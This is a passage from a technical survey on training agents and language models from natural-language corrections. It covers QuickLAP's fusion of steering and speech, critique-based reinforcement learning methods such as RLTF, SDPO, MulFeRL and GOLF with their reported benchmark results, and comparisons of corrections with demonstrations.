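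The follow-up, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), adds a way to choose which trajectory to show next. The best trajectory is one where the system can't predict the person's feedback but the person will be sure of it. For example, if the system has already learned that the person dislikes fast movements, another fast trajectory will probably produce another "slower" and teach it little. In a study with 10 people, choosing trajectories this way raised survey scores by an average of 8.31% compared with choosing at random.

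### Combining words with physical corrections

A person can also correct a robot by pushing it or taking the wheel. This shows how the movement should change but not why. When a driver steers around a cone, the car moves away from both the cone and the middle of its lane. A system that learns only from the steering may infer that the driver dislikes the middle of the lane. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related limit. Comparing corrected trajectories with the originals rules out fewer possible rewards than comparing arbitrary pairs of trajectories, because a corrected trajectory always starts from the same state as the original.

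Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use the driver's words to decide what the steering meant. For each feature, ΔΦ is the amount by which the physical correction changed it. GPT-4o reads the driver's remark together with these changes and produces three things for each feature:

- whether the remark is about this feature (yes or no)
- a suggested change in its weight, μ
- its confidence in that suggestion, from 0 to 1

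The system then updates each weight θ separately:

new θ = θ + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

The larger Λ is, the less the weight changes. With the study's settings, Λ is about 1 if the remark concerns the feature and about a million if it doesn't. σ² measures uncertainty about the words, and is large when confidence is low.

Suppose the driver steers away from a cone and says, "Steer clear of the cone." The cone feature rises by 0.4 and the lane feature falls by 0.3. With steering alone, the weights would change by +0.4 and −0.3. GPT-4o marks only the cone as relevant, so the lane weight hardly moves. If it suggests a change of 2 for the cone, the result depends on its confidence:

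| Confidence | σ² (approximate) | Change in the cone weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | +0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | +1.98 |

At low confidence the system relies on the steering, and at high confidence it relies on the words.

Abi Nader and colleagues tested this in four simulated driving scenes. The table gives the error in the learned weights after four corrections. In the "relevance only" version, words determine which weights can change but not by how much.

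| Scene | Steering only | Relevance only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Three lanes, with a car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Only the two simplest scenes support the error reduction of over 70% given in the paper's summary. The reduction was 23% with three lanes and 35% with four. Vague remarks still helped. Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.51 for steering alone, 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone".

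In simulation, a version of QuickLAP that updated the weights only from the words did about as well as the full system. It did significantly worse than the full system with 15 non-expert drivers, who said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't match any of the system's features. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake, and the words kept the system from learning the wrong thing from the steering. People found QuickLAP significantly more understandable than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use.

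### Does a number throw away the sentence?

The main objection to all these methods is that a number holds much less information than a sentence. This is certainly true if the sentence becomes one score for the whole attempt. "You put the cup down too early" and "you picked up the wrong cup" might both become −10, and the agent couldn't tell which mistake it had made. A single score can be enough when it tracks progress closely, as in Co-Reyes and colleagues' block-pushing task.

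But these methods produce a function that can score any trajectory, and much of a sentence's content can survive in the shape of that function. What survives differs between them:

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | Approval or disapproval, and what it was about | Which part of an attempt was good or bad |
| Martín-Urcelay and colleagues | Which states are good or bad, including unvisited ones | How good or bad they are, and directions for moving |
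| Yang and colleagues | The direction of the change, and its priority over other changes | Most of the difference between "slightly" and "much" |
| QuickLAP | Which features matter, by how much, and how clear the remark was | Anything not on its list of features |

The loss in the third row occurs because training keeps all sentence vectors at about the same length. A weighted sum of features also represents order poorly. For example, the correction "You skipped the second step" has no effect unless a feature records whether the agent completed that step.

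A reward also leaves out how to do the task. "Grip the handle from above" can become a reward for gripping from above, but the agent must still find the movement by trial and error or planning. When a correction names an exact action, it is probably more efficient to give the sentence to a policy that can follow it. A reward makes more sense for preferences that should apply in many places, such as keeping away from cones.

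### How a wrong translation appears in behavior

An agent with a badly translated reward can look skilful while doing the wrong thing. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model that has learned to favour red makes no mistakes on this data. When the robot later has to choose between a small red box and a large blue one, it picks up the red one.

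A car that learned only from steering around cones would have the same problem. Its reward would put too little weight on keeping to the middle of the lane, so it might drift on an empty road. An agent that hasn't finished learning gets a low score from its own reward model, so if the score is high but a person watching thinks the behavior is bad, the fault is more likely in the reward than in the agent's skill.

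Hwang and colleagues reduce the problem by asking people for a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". They split the reward for a trajectory into a part that matches the reason's direction in vector space and a part that doesn't, and train the first part to explain the preference. This made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate when the misleading patterns changed. A reason helps only if the language model represents it correctly, so the translation still needs checking. Several checks follow from these studies:

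- **Look at the translation before training on it.** Weights and state labels are short enough to read. If "yellow is bad" raises the weight for yellow, someone can see the error before it affects the agent. In the grid experiment, only 70.6% of the labels were correct even with writing instructions.
- **Use several language models.** When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues gave the same comments to five models, 84% of the labels that all five produced were correct, compared with 43% of those that only one produced. But 16% of the unanimous labels were still wrong, so agreement can't replace a person's check.
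- **Swap the features that usually occur together.** Show the reward model a large blue box and a small red one, or a cone on the other side of the road, and see which trajectory it prefers.
- **Say the opposite.** "Slower" and "faster" should push the reward in opposite directions. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the sentence vector pointed the wrong way for 15 to 17% of test examples.
- **Watch the trajectory that the reward ranks highest.** In Hirota and colleagues' simulations, a reward model trained on preference labels got better at predicting preferences on average while the trajectory it ranked highest got worse. An agent looks for the highest reward, so an average can hide the error that matters most.
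- **Ask about whatever is still uncertain.** *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that shows people pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in the features it is unsure about. After "be careful", for instance, a car could show one route close to the cone and another close to the puddle, and ask which is better.

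## Training the agent to do without the correction

A reward built from corrections still works after the agent stops seeing the corrections. Developers of language models want critiques to have a similarly lasting effect, because a person who asks a chatbot to solve a logic puzzle wants the right answer at once and usually has no critique to offer. But learning to revise well doesn't necessarily improve a model's first answers. Most remedies use self-distillation, which trains a model to behave without a hint the way it already behaves with one.

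### Rewarding the first attempt or the whole conversation

In February 2026, Song and colleagues named this problem reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). If y₀ is a model's answer to a question x₀, y₁ is its revision after a critique, and R is the reward for an answer, there are two possible objectives:

multi-turn objective = expected value of R(y₀) + R(y₁)

single-turn objective = expected value of R(y₀)

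Suppose one model answers 40% of questions correctly at first and 80% after a critique, while another answers 60% correctly both times. Both score 1.2 on the multi-turn objective, but the second model is better for anyone who asks only once. A model can also raise its score without learning anything from the content of the critiques, because the objective would still make sense if they were meaningless text.

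Practice at revising sometimes improves a model's first attempts, but developers can't rely on it. On most of Song and colleagues' tests, first answers were about as good after training on the multi-turn objective as after ordinary single-turn training. The one large exception was a grid puzzle called Binary Matrix, where 95.0% of first answers were correct after multi-turn training and 12.5% after single-turn training. In *Progress-SQL* (2026), models learned to turn questions into database queries while receiving diagnostic feedback over several turns. They then made fewer structural errors in their first queries, without any feedback. The researchers hypothesize that the models absorbed patterns of debugging.

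### Training on the corrected second attempt

The simplest method is to collect good revisions and train the model to produce them on its first attempt. Tayal and colleagues trace this to Scheurer and colleagues, who in 2023 trained a language model on revised answers and left the critiques out of the training text. Later systems include the critiques, which teaches a model to follow a critique rather than to work without one.

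Imitation of this kind learns nothing from revisions that fail. Song and colleagues' first method, RLTF-SD (for self-distillation), uses both kinds:

1. The model answers a question several times.
2. The feedback provider writes a critique of each answer.
3. The model revises each answer with the critique in view.
4. Training makes each revised answer more or less likely as a response to the question alone, depending on how good it was.

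The last step needs a standard for "good", which usually comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common way to train language models on checkable questions. GRPO takes a group of answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

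If every answer in the group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This is a particular problem for revisions, because a good critique makes nearly all of them correct. If each of N revisions is correct with probability p, the chance that they all get the same reward is:

p^N + (1 − p)^N

With eight revisions and a 95% success rate, the probability that all eight succeed is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. The update vanishes in those cases, even though the model has just produced the answers it should learn from.

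Song and colleagues' solution is to compare each revision with the average reward of the *first* attempts:

advantage of revision i = R(revision i) − average R of the first attempts

Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and then all eight revisions are. Each revision has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0 over the average revision, but 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 over the average first attempt, so the model learns from all eight if the first attempts are the baseline. With that baseline, a correct revision's advantage shrinks as first attempts improve, falling to 0.125 once seven of eight are correct. If every first attempt and every revision fails, the advantage is still zero.

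### Why they dropped the importance weights

There is a mismatch in this procedure. The model wrote the revisions after reading a critique, but training changes how it answers without one. The textbook remedy is to multiply each revision's effect by an importance weight:

W = π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁)

The weight's numerator is the probability that the model writes this revision from the question alone, and its denominator is the probability that the model writes it when it also sees the first attempt and the critique (x₁). With these weights, the average update is in exactly the direction that improves the single-turn objective.

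In practice the weights vary by orders of magnitude, because W is a product over all the tokens in the answer. If each token is 5% less likely without the critique, a revision of 50 tokens has a weight of about 0.08 and one of 200 tokens has a weight of about 0.00004. The largest weights go to revisions the model could almost have written without the critique.

Song and colleagues tried the full weights and two ways of limiting them. Training was most stable and results were best when they left the weights out and treated each revision as if the model had written it unaided. This makes the updates slightly biased, but they found that the bias did less harm than the noise from the weights.

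### Predicting the critique

Their second method, RLTF-FM (for feedback modeling), trains the model to write the critique itself. The model sees the question and its own answer, and it has to predict each token the feedback provider wrote. The full objective is:

multi-turn objective − λ × (average of −log p(critique | question, answer))

The number λ sets how much the prediction counts. In a logic puzzle, the critique might be "You assumed that A tells the truth without checking B's statement." A failed attempt that earns a reward of 0 still comes with a critique like this, and the agent can learn from every word of it.

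Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques improves answers because both tasks use the same internal representation of the problem. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts needs on the order of 100 attempts to reliably estimate even one component of the update from rewards alone, but it receives a critique after every attempt. Their mathematical analysis supports this for a simplified model early in training, when the data are fixed, but doesn't cover a whole training run.

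A model trained to predict critiques can also criticise its own answers when no feedback provider is available. Song and colleagues let a model do this for up to five rounds. Its answers improved more than those of models trained without critique prediction, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### What the two methods achieved

The learner was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the scores for its first answers, without any critique. Each score is the share of correct answers, except for story writing, which a language model marked out of 10.

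| Test | Before training | GRPO, single-turn | GRPO, multi-turn | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, first training set | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, second training set | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
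| Story writing (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both RLTF methods more than doubled the score of single-turn GRPO on Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles in which the model has to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, they added only 2 to 8 percentage points. Song and colleagues suggest that the methods help most when the test resembles the training data, as it does with the puzzles.

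Another experiment replaced each critique with "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". RLTF-SD did clearly worse with these messages, so the content of the critiques matters and a second try alone is not enough. In Knights and Knaves, multi-turn GRPO led to similar first answers with the critiques and with the bare messages, which fits the idea that it barely uses the critiques to improve the first attempt.

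The critiques came from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, nearly 30 times as many as the learner had, while standard GRPO used only rewards. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge of the puzzles. The learner could perhaps also have picked up that knowledge by imitating the larger model's solutions, but the study doesn't test this.

### Rescoring the first attempt

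Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, published a different method a few days earlier, in January. Their self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) needs no second attempt. After the model has answered and received feedback, SDPO shows the same model the question and the feedback, and calculates how likely each token of the *original* answer now is. The researchers call the model in this role the self-teacher. The advantage of a token is:

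A = log [ p(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / p(token | question, answer so far) ]

In SDPO, a token's advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if the feedback makes it less likely. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but SDPO can single out the few that were wrong.

In one SDPO example, the model is asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's range stops just before its second number, so the mistake is the "+ 1". If the model gave "+" a probability of 0.9 before reading the feedback and 0.1 after, the advantage of "+" is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. A closing bracket, which would have been correct, might rise from 0.05 to 0.8 and get an advantage of +2.8. The probabilities of the other tokens in the line hardly change. SDPO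 calculates advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it can make the bracket more likely even though the model never wrote it.

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. The feedback was the kind a contest website gives, such as "division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused it. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. Imitating the self-teacher's successful answers, as in the 2023 approach, raised it to 42.7%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

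The error messages don't explain all of this gain. If the model had solved a problem in another attempt in the same group, SDPO showed that solution to the self-teacher as well. Hübotter and colleagues compared the ingredients after 60 training steps:

| What the self-teacher saw | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
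| Both, and the original attempt | 44.5% |

SDPO reached roughly GRPO's final level with error messages alone. Adding the original attempt made the results worse because the self-teacher tended to stick to it.

SDPO depends on how well the model can already use feedback. Its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. With the older 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it did worse than GRPO. Mixing the two kinds of advantage helped the weakest Qwen3 model but slightly held back the stronger ones.

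The self-teacher also changes during training, since it is the same model as the agent. When it changed freely, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Freezing it at its starting point gave 48.8%, and letting it change slowly gave about 50%.

One experiment shows that feedback can help before any attempt succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues took nine very hard programming problems and repeatedly updated the model on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a long conversation in which the model could read the earlier feedback. The self-teacher could solve almost none of these problems when training began. It could apparently still tell which parts of an attempt were wrong, and the resulting small updates to the model added up.

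### How to word a critique for rescoring

Rescoring is sensitive to wording because it compares the feedback with the answer token by token. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The self-teacher received either a reference solution or a critique that followed the model's own steps. The critic, a larger model with access to the reference solution, copied each correct step word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones.

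| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% |
| Critique that follows the model's steps | 35.83% |

A reference solution usually takes a different route or uses different notation, so it lowers the probability of tokens throughout the answer, even in correct steps. A short remark such as "This step is correct" has the same problem, because the self-teacher drifts towards other wordings unless it can see the original one. A critic for this kind of training therefore has to repeat a lot of text that a person would leave out.

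The test had only 30 problems with 12 answers each, so the critique's lead over the reference solution is about 19 answers out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also used the same test problems to pick each method's best point in training, which inflates all the scores.

### Learning from questions the model always fails

GRPO provides no training signal on a question if every attempt fails. Critiques should be most valuable on these questions, and two methods use them mainly there.

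Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, have the model attempt each question eight times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, ordinary GRPO can use the difference, and MulFeRL adds no feedback. If all eight fail, a critic writes one summary of what went wrong and how to fix it. The model reads this in a fixed slot inside its reasoning and tries eight more times. What happens next depends on the results:

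- If some of the new attempts succeed, MulFeRL applies GRPO to them.
- If all of them succeed, GRPO has no contrast to work with. MulFeRL instead pairs each success with a failure from the previous round and trains the model to favor the success.
- If all of them fail, the critic tries once more. If that fails too, the model skips the question.

They trained two models on 4,000 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the critic for every method that used one. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, during which the models received no feedback.

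| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 61.2 |
| SDPO | 38.8 | 61.5 |
| RLTF-FM | 39.1 | 62.8 |
| Critique-GRPO, which adds revised answers to GRPO | 42.8 | 63.7 |
| MulFeRL | 46.3 | 68.4 |

SDPO and RLTF-FM performed about the same as GRPO here, although the original papers reported large gains. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and researchers usually tune their own method most carefully. It also left out RLTF-SD. But it partly agrees with Song and colleagues' own results, which also showed small gains in mathematics.

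MulFeRL's success is surprising given RLTF's results. MulFeRL's GRPO step rewards new attempts made with the critique still in context, so it doesn't directly train the model to answer without one. Only the pairing step does that, by making the original failures less likely. On one competition test, removing the extra rounds of feedback lowered the score from 24.0% to 16.0%, and removing only the pairing step lowered it to 19.7%. Skill at answering with a critique therefore seems to have carried over to answering without one. Multi-turn training mostly failed to achieve this in Song and colleagues' experiments, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

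The results depended heavily on the quality of the critic. With critiques from the untrained Qwen3-4B itself, MulFeRL still averaged 65.6, but SDPO fell to 60.1 and RLTF-FM to 59.7, both below GRPO without critiques. With a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, MulFeRL only matched GRPO. MulFeRL also takes longer to train than the other methods because of the extra attempts.

Huang and colleagues' method, GOLF, gives the model all the failed attempts and their critiques in a single prompt for writing new answers, since different attempts often contain different correct pieces. If all the original attempts failed, the model would learn nothing from the question, so GOLF replaces one of them with a successful new answer. With eight attempts, this raises the average reward from 0 to 0.125, giving the new answer an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others −0.125.

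The new answer raises the same problem of importance weights as in RLTF, because the model wrote it with help. GOLF keeps the ratio between the two probabilities but applies a function to it:

f(u) = u / (u + 0.1)

A token with a ratio of 1 gets a weight of 0.91, and one with a ratio of 0.01 gets 0.09. A hundredfold difference in ratio becomes a tenfold difference in weight, so the model can still learn from tokens it would rarely have written on its own.

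On tests of general conversation and writing, GOLF raised Llama 3.1's average score to 50.2, compared with 40.9 for Critique-GRPO. It raised Qwen3-8B's to 69.3, compared with 67.1 for the best alternative. GOLF matched the final performance of reward-only training in slightly less than half as many steps. Huang and colleagues used language models as judges in both training and these tests, but used different models for each.

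*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes the difficulty with repeated failure to the feedback itself, because an error message often shows that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure. When successes were rare, performance dropped if the self-teacher saw only the raw message. Having the self-teacher first explain the failure and note a lesson for later recovered much of the loss.

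### The programming gains did not carry over to new problems

The most damaging criticism of SDPO is that its main result could mean either that the model had become better at programming or that it had learned the particular problems it was evaluated on. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on all 131 LiveCodeBench problems, withholding half of each problem's software tests, and then evaluated it on the same problems with all the tests.

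Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, separated the two in October by training on half the problems and testing on the other half. These are the changes in accuracy on unseen problems, in percentage points:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

On the training problems, SDPO gained 17 to 18 points even on software tests it had not seen, so it had learned working programs for those problems. It also produced fewer distinct programs per problem than GRPO did. SDPO was ahead on the training problems after about 80 steps, where the original comparison stopped, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen3 models with longer training.

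SDPO and GRPO trained on the same half of LiveCodeBench, only about 65 problems, and GRPO improved on new ones. The small training set therefore can't fully explain why SDPO memorised, though SDPO might memorise less with thousands of problems.

In science questions, SDPO and GRPO improved about equally on the subject the model trained on. After training on one of four sciences, however, SDPO lowered accuracy in the other areas by an average of 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. (These experiments used the model's own correct answers as feedback, without any critiques.)

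Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the directions of the updates. A small update improves performance on new problems only if it points in broadly the same direction as the update GRPO would make on those problems. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO's training updates scored +0.12 and SDPO's −0.17. SDPO's updates were very consistent from run to run, so its training signal is precise, as intended, but it doesn't reliably improve answers to other problems. Adhinarta and colleagues didn't test either RLTF method.

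### What a model may lose with its "wait" and "hmm"

Hübotter and colleagues observed that SDPO made answers much shorter, which they saw as an advantage. On one chemistry question, the SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764 tokens, while the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, argue that words of doubt, such as "perhaps" and "hmm", can be useful, because a model that writes "wait" may be about to notice a mistake. They gave a reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong, with and without the solution in view. The model used about 183 words of doubt per answer without the solution and about 9 with it. In self-distillation, the student copies a version of itself that has seen the solution,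 so it learns to sound certain without having the knowledge that justified the certainty.

To test whether this matters, they trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on answers written without the solution lowered its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on answers written with access to the solution lowered it to 20.2%. SDPO also lowered the AIME score, by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the self-teacher received only the final write-up of the solution and not the reasoning behind it.

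The researchers think chemistry was different because its training questions covered a narrow range and its test questions were similar. Expressing doubt about its own reasoning helps a model more on new kinds of problems. The researchers tested solutions rather than critiques. A critique that points to one faulty step reveals less than a solution, so it might do less harm.

Results from a related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), raise the question of whether the hint matters. OPSD works much like SDPO, but its self-teacher is given a reference solution instead of error messages and stays frozen (*One Symptom, Three Levers*, 2026). Adhinarta and colleagues gave this self-teacher the solution to a different problem, a control much like the mismatched critiques in earlier studies. For Qwen3-8B, the average mathematics score was 65.1% with the mismatched solution, 65.0% with the right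 one and 65.3% with none.

Running the self-teacher, but not the student, in a mode that reasons at length before answering did make a difference. The student's score without that mode rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the self-teacher was given the correct solution and to 44.6% when it was given none, mainly because the student had learned to reason at length. Kara and Ersoy used the same combination of modes, so part of their method's lead over GRPO may have the same cause. The combination can't explain why step-by-step critiques beat reference solutions, since it was used with both.

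### Other failures, and one combination that helped

SDPO can also fail completely. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO's mathematics score fell to zero within 20 training steps on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) found that self-distillation in general has trouble with such base models, perhaps because they can't interpret the feedback in their prompt. It adds that flawed feedback may reinforce wrong steps, because the student has to follow the self-teacher closely. In Li and colleagues' comparison, however, SDPO improved an older base model by nearly 9 points.

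In other cases the student doesn't learn even though the self-teacher is good. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) examines agents that alternate between reasoning and searching for documents. The agents often did better with feedback in the prompt, but training didn't reliably teach them to do as well without it. After an early improvement, they fell back on stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question. So it is necessary to check that feedback improves the next attempt, but this doesn't guarantee that training on the feedback will work.

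Predicting feedback may make self-distillation more dependable, because a self-teacher has to understand the feedback to pass on anything useful. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) combines the two for an agent that handles simulated retail customers. Learning to predict the environment's responses made the self-teacher better at using them, and self-distillation in turn improved the predictions.

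### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good revisions | Critiques, and a way to pick out the good revisions | Learns nothing from failed revisions |
| RLTF-SD | A critique, a second attempt and a reward for both attempts | No signal if every attempt and revision fails |
| RLTF-FM | Critiques that the model can learn to predict | Small gains in mathematics; worse than GRPO with a weak critic |
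| SDPO | Feedback that the model can already use, but no second attempt | Small models, new programming problems, and mathematics when the self-teacher sees the solution |
| MulFeRL | An automatic check of answers, and a critic for questions the model always fails | Extra training time; ignores near misses in groups with any success |
| GOLF | Rewards and critiques for a whole group of attempts | Nothing to add to the group if the new answers also fail |

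GRPO is still a strong default when a developer has a reliable answer checker, and critiques seem most useful on questions where GRPO gets no training signal. SDPO takes little extra compute to try because it generates no extra answers, but it's worth holding out whole problems for testing and tracking scores in other subjects. These methods are specific to language models, which can read and act on a critique from the start. CoachSI's robot instead learns from hindsight relabeling, in which the system stores a finished attempt under a different instruction.

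### Most of the feedback did not come from people

Song and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all used large language models as critics, and Hübotter and colleagues used the output of running code. Kara and Ersoy list two other projects from 2026 that learned from users, but these are exceptions. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the methods would handle the short, inconsistent remarks that crowdworkers wrote for CORGI. Song and colleagues expect that real feedback would need filtering first.

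*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* comes closer to those conditions, since its feedback on simulated conversations is subjective and covers several qualities at once. A judge turns the comments into a reflection on what to change, and the model revises its answer using that reflection rather than the raw comments.

In *More Than a Score*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) present VerRec, which trains a product recommender with feedback from simulated customers. A language model takes up to ten of a customer's past reviews, along with other buyers' opinions of the recommended product, and writes the review this customer would probably leave. The recommender uses that review to make a second recommendation, and training uses both recommendations. After training, the simulated customer is no longer needed. VerRec improved recommendations on three sets of Amazon reviews.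 The reward depends on which product the real customer chose next, so an unrealistic review can waste an attempt but can't make a wrong recommendation count as correct.

People could supply critiques for some of these methods more easily than for others. RLTF needs a critique for nearly every failed attempt, and Kara and Ersoy's critic has to copy out every correct step. MulFeRL needs only one summary per group of eight failures, and fewer summaries as the model improves. Li and colleagues mention human users as a possible source of feedback but tested only models as critics.

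## Corrections compared with expert demonstrations as training data

Someone with an hour to teach a robot can spend it writing corrections or recording demonstrations. Only a few studies compare the two directly, and their results depend partly on what the researchers kept equal between the two methods.

### What a fair comparison keeps equal

| Kept equal | Question it answers | What it can hide |
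|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Does one correction teach more than one demonstration? | One may take much longer to produce than the other |
| Teacher's time | Which is the better use of an hour? | The skill the teacher needs, and the cost of teaching the agent to understand words |
| Information | Does the form matter if the content is the same? | A sentence and a movement rarely have the same content |

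If a demonstration takes three minutes and a correction takes one, a comparison of 20 with 20 looks fair but gives the demonstrator three times as long. *TANDEM* (2026), which presents a way to collect robot demonstrations, treats the person's time as a budget instead. If c(τ) is the time someone spends operating the robot to record demonstration τ, a dataset D costs:

C(D) = Σ c(τ)

The aim is to find the dataset that produces the highest average success rate while C(D) stays within the budget. The same formula could cover corrections if c included the time spent watching an attempt and finding the fault.

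Counting only the effort spent on each new task leaves out the effort of first teaching the agent what corrections mean, which was very large for GPL. Suppose this teaching takes G hours once, and each new task then takes c hours of corrections or d hours of demonstrations. Corrections save time overall only if there are more than G / (d − c) new tasks, which is 20 tasks when G = 30, d = 2 and c = 0.5.

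### Comments on a model's own captions

Ling and Fidler compared comments on a model's captions with new captions that people had written for the same photographs. Crowdworkers rated 9,000 of the model's captions, and the researchers collected detailed feedback on 4,174 of those with errors. The comments averaged eight words. When a word needed replacing, 89% of the comments included the correct word.

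A separate "feedback network" turned each comment into a reward. Given the comment and a newly generated caption, it labeled each phrase in the caption as correct (+1), wrong (−1) or not relevant (0). For the comment "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat", the phrase "a cat" would get −1, "a dog" +1 and "on a sidewalk" 0. The network could therefore use one comment to score many later captions of the same photograph. It labeled about 75% of phrases correctly in a test on new feedback.

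The researchers counted each comment and each caption as one item to keep the amount of data roughly equal. The scores combine several standard measures of how closely a caption's wording matches human captions.

| Data for each photograph | Score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 104.12 |
| Five human captions | 106.55 |
| Four human captions and the feedback | 107.67 |
| One human caption | 104.93 |
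| One corrected caption | 105.50 |
| One corrected caption and the feedback | 106.03 |

(Where the model's caption had no correction, the last two rows used a human caption.)

Replacing one of five human captions with feedback added 1.1 points. A corrected caption also improved the model more than a new one did, probably because it kept what the model had got right and changed only the faulty phrase. The last row isn't an equal comparison, since that model received an extra item.

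The advantage is small: no individual measure rose by more than half a point when feedback replaced the fifth caption, and the paper gives no margins of error. The word count also understates the work of giving feedback, because workers had to highlight each mistake, classify it and type a replacement. The feedback network learned from all of this. The study therefore supports the idea that a model can learn more from a comment on its own error than from another good example, but not the idea that giving feedback is a better use of a worker's time.

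### Advice that covers many steps at once

Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2021), tried to measure the teacher's effort directly. Their agent first uses reinforcement learning to learn to follow simple advice, such as which direction to go. It then uses that skill to learn to follow more abstract advice, such as a waypoint or a subgoal in words ("Open the blue door"). On a new task, a coach guides the agent with advice, and a second policy learns to imitate the guided attempts without seeing the advice.

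They count "advice units", where each reward, piece of advice or demonstrated action from the teacher is one unit. In a simple maze, the best form of advice needed an eighth as many units as demonstrations, even including the units the agent used to learn what advice meant. The savings offset those initial units after four new mazes.

In BabyAI, a grid world with doors, keys and balls, the advantage was smaller. The table shows the published success rates, averaged over seven new test environments, at the point in training where the researchers compared the methods.

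| What a scripted teacher gave | Average success |
|---|---|
| Rewards | 6% |
| Advice on every action | 26% |
| Demonstrations | 26% |
| Subgoals in words | 33% |
| Waypoints | 36% |

Advice was better than demonstrations only when it gave subgoals or waypoints, each of which covers many actions. Advice that specified every action was no better than demonstrating every action.

But a unit isn't a fixed amount of effort, since pressing an arrow key is easier than choosing a waypoint. Watkins and colleagues therefore also gave people 30 minutes to teach an agent in BabyAI, either by clicking on waypoints or by demonstrating with the arrow keys. Agents taught by demonstration succeeded slightly more often and more consistently. This is weak evidence, with only three runs per method, and the experiment didn't test typed sentences, but it does show that using fewer units may not save time.

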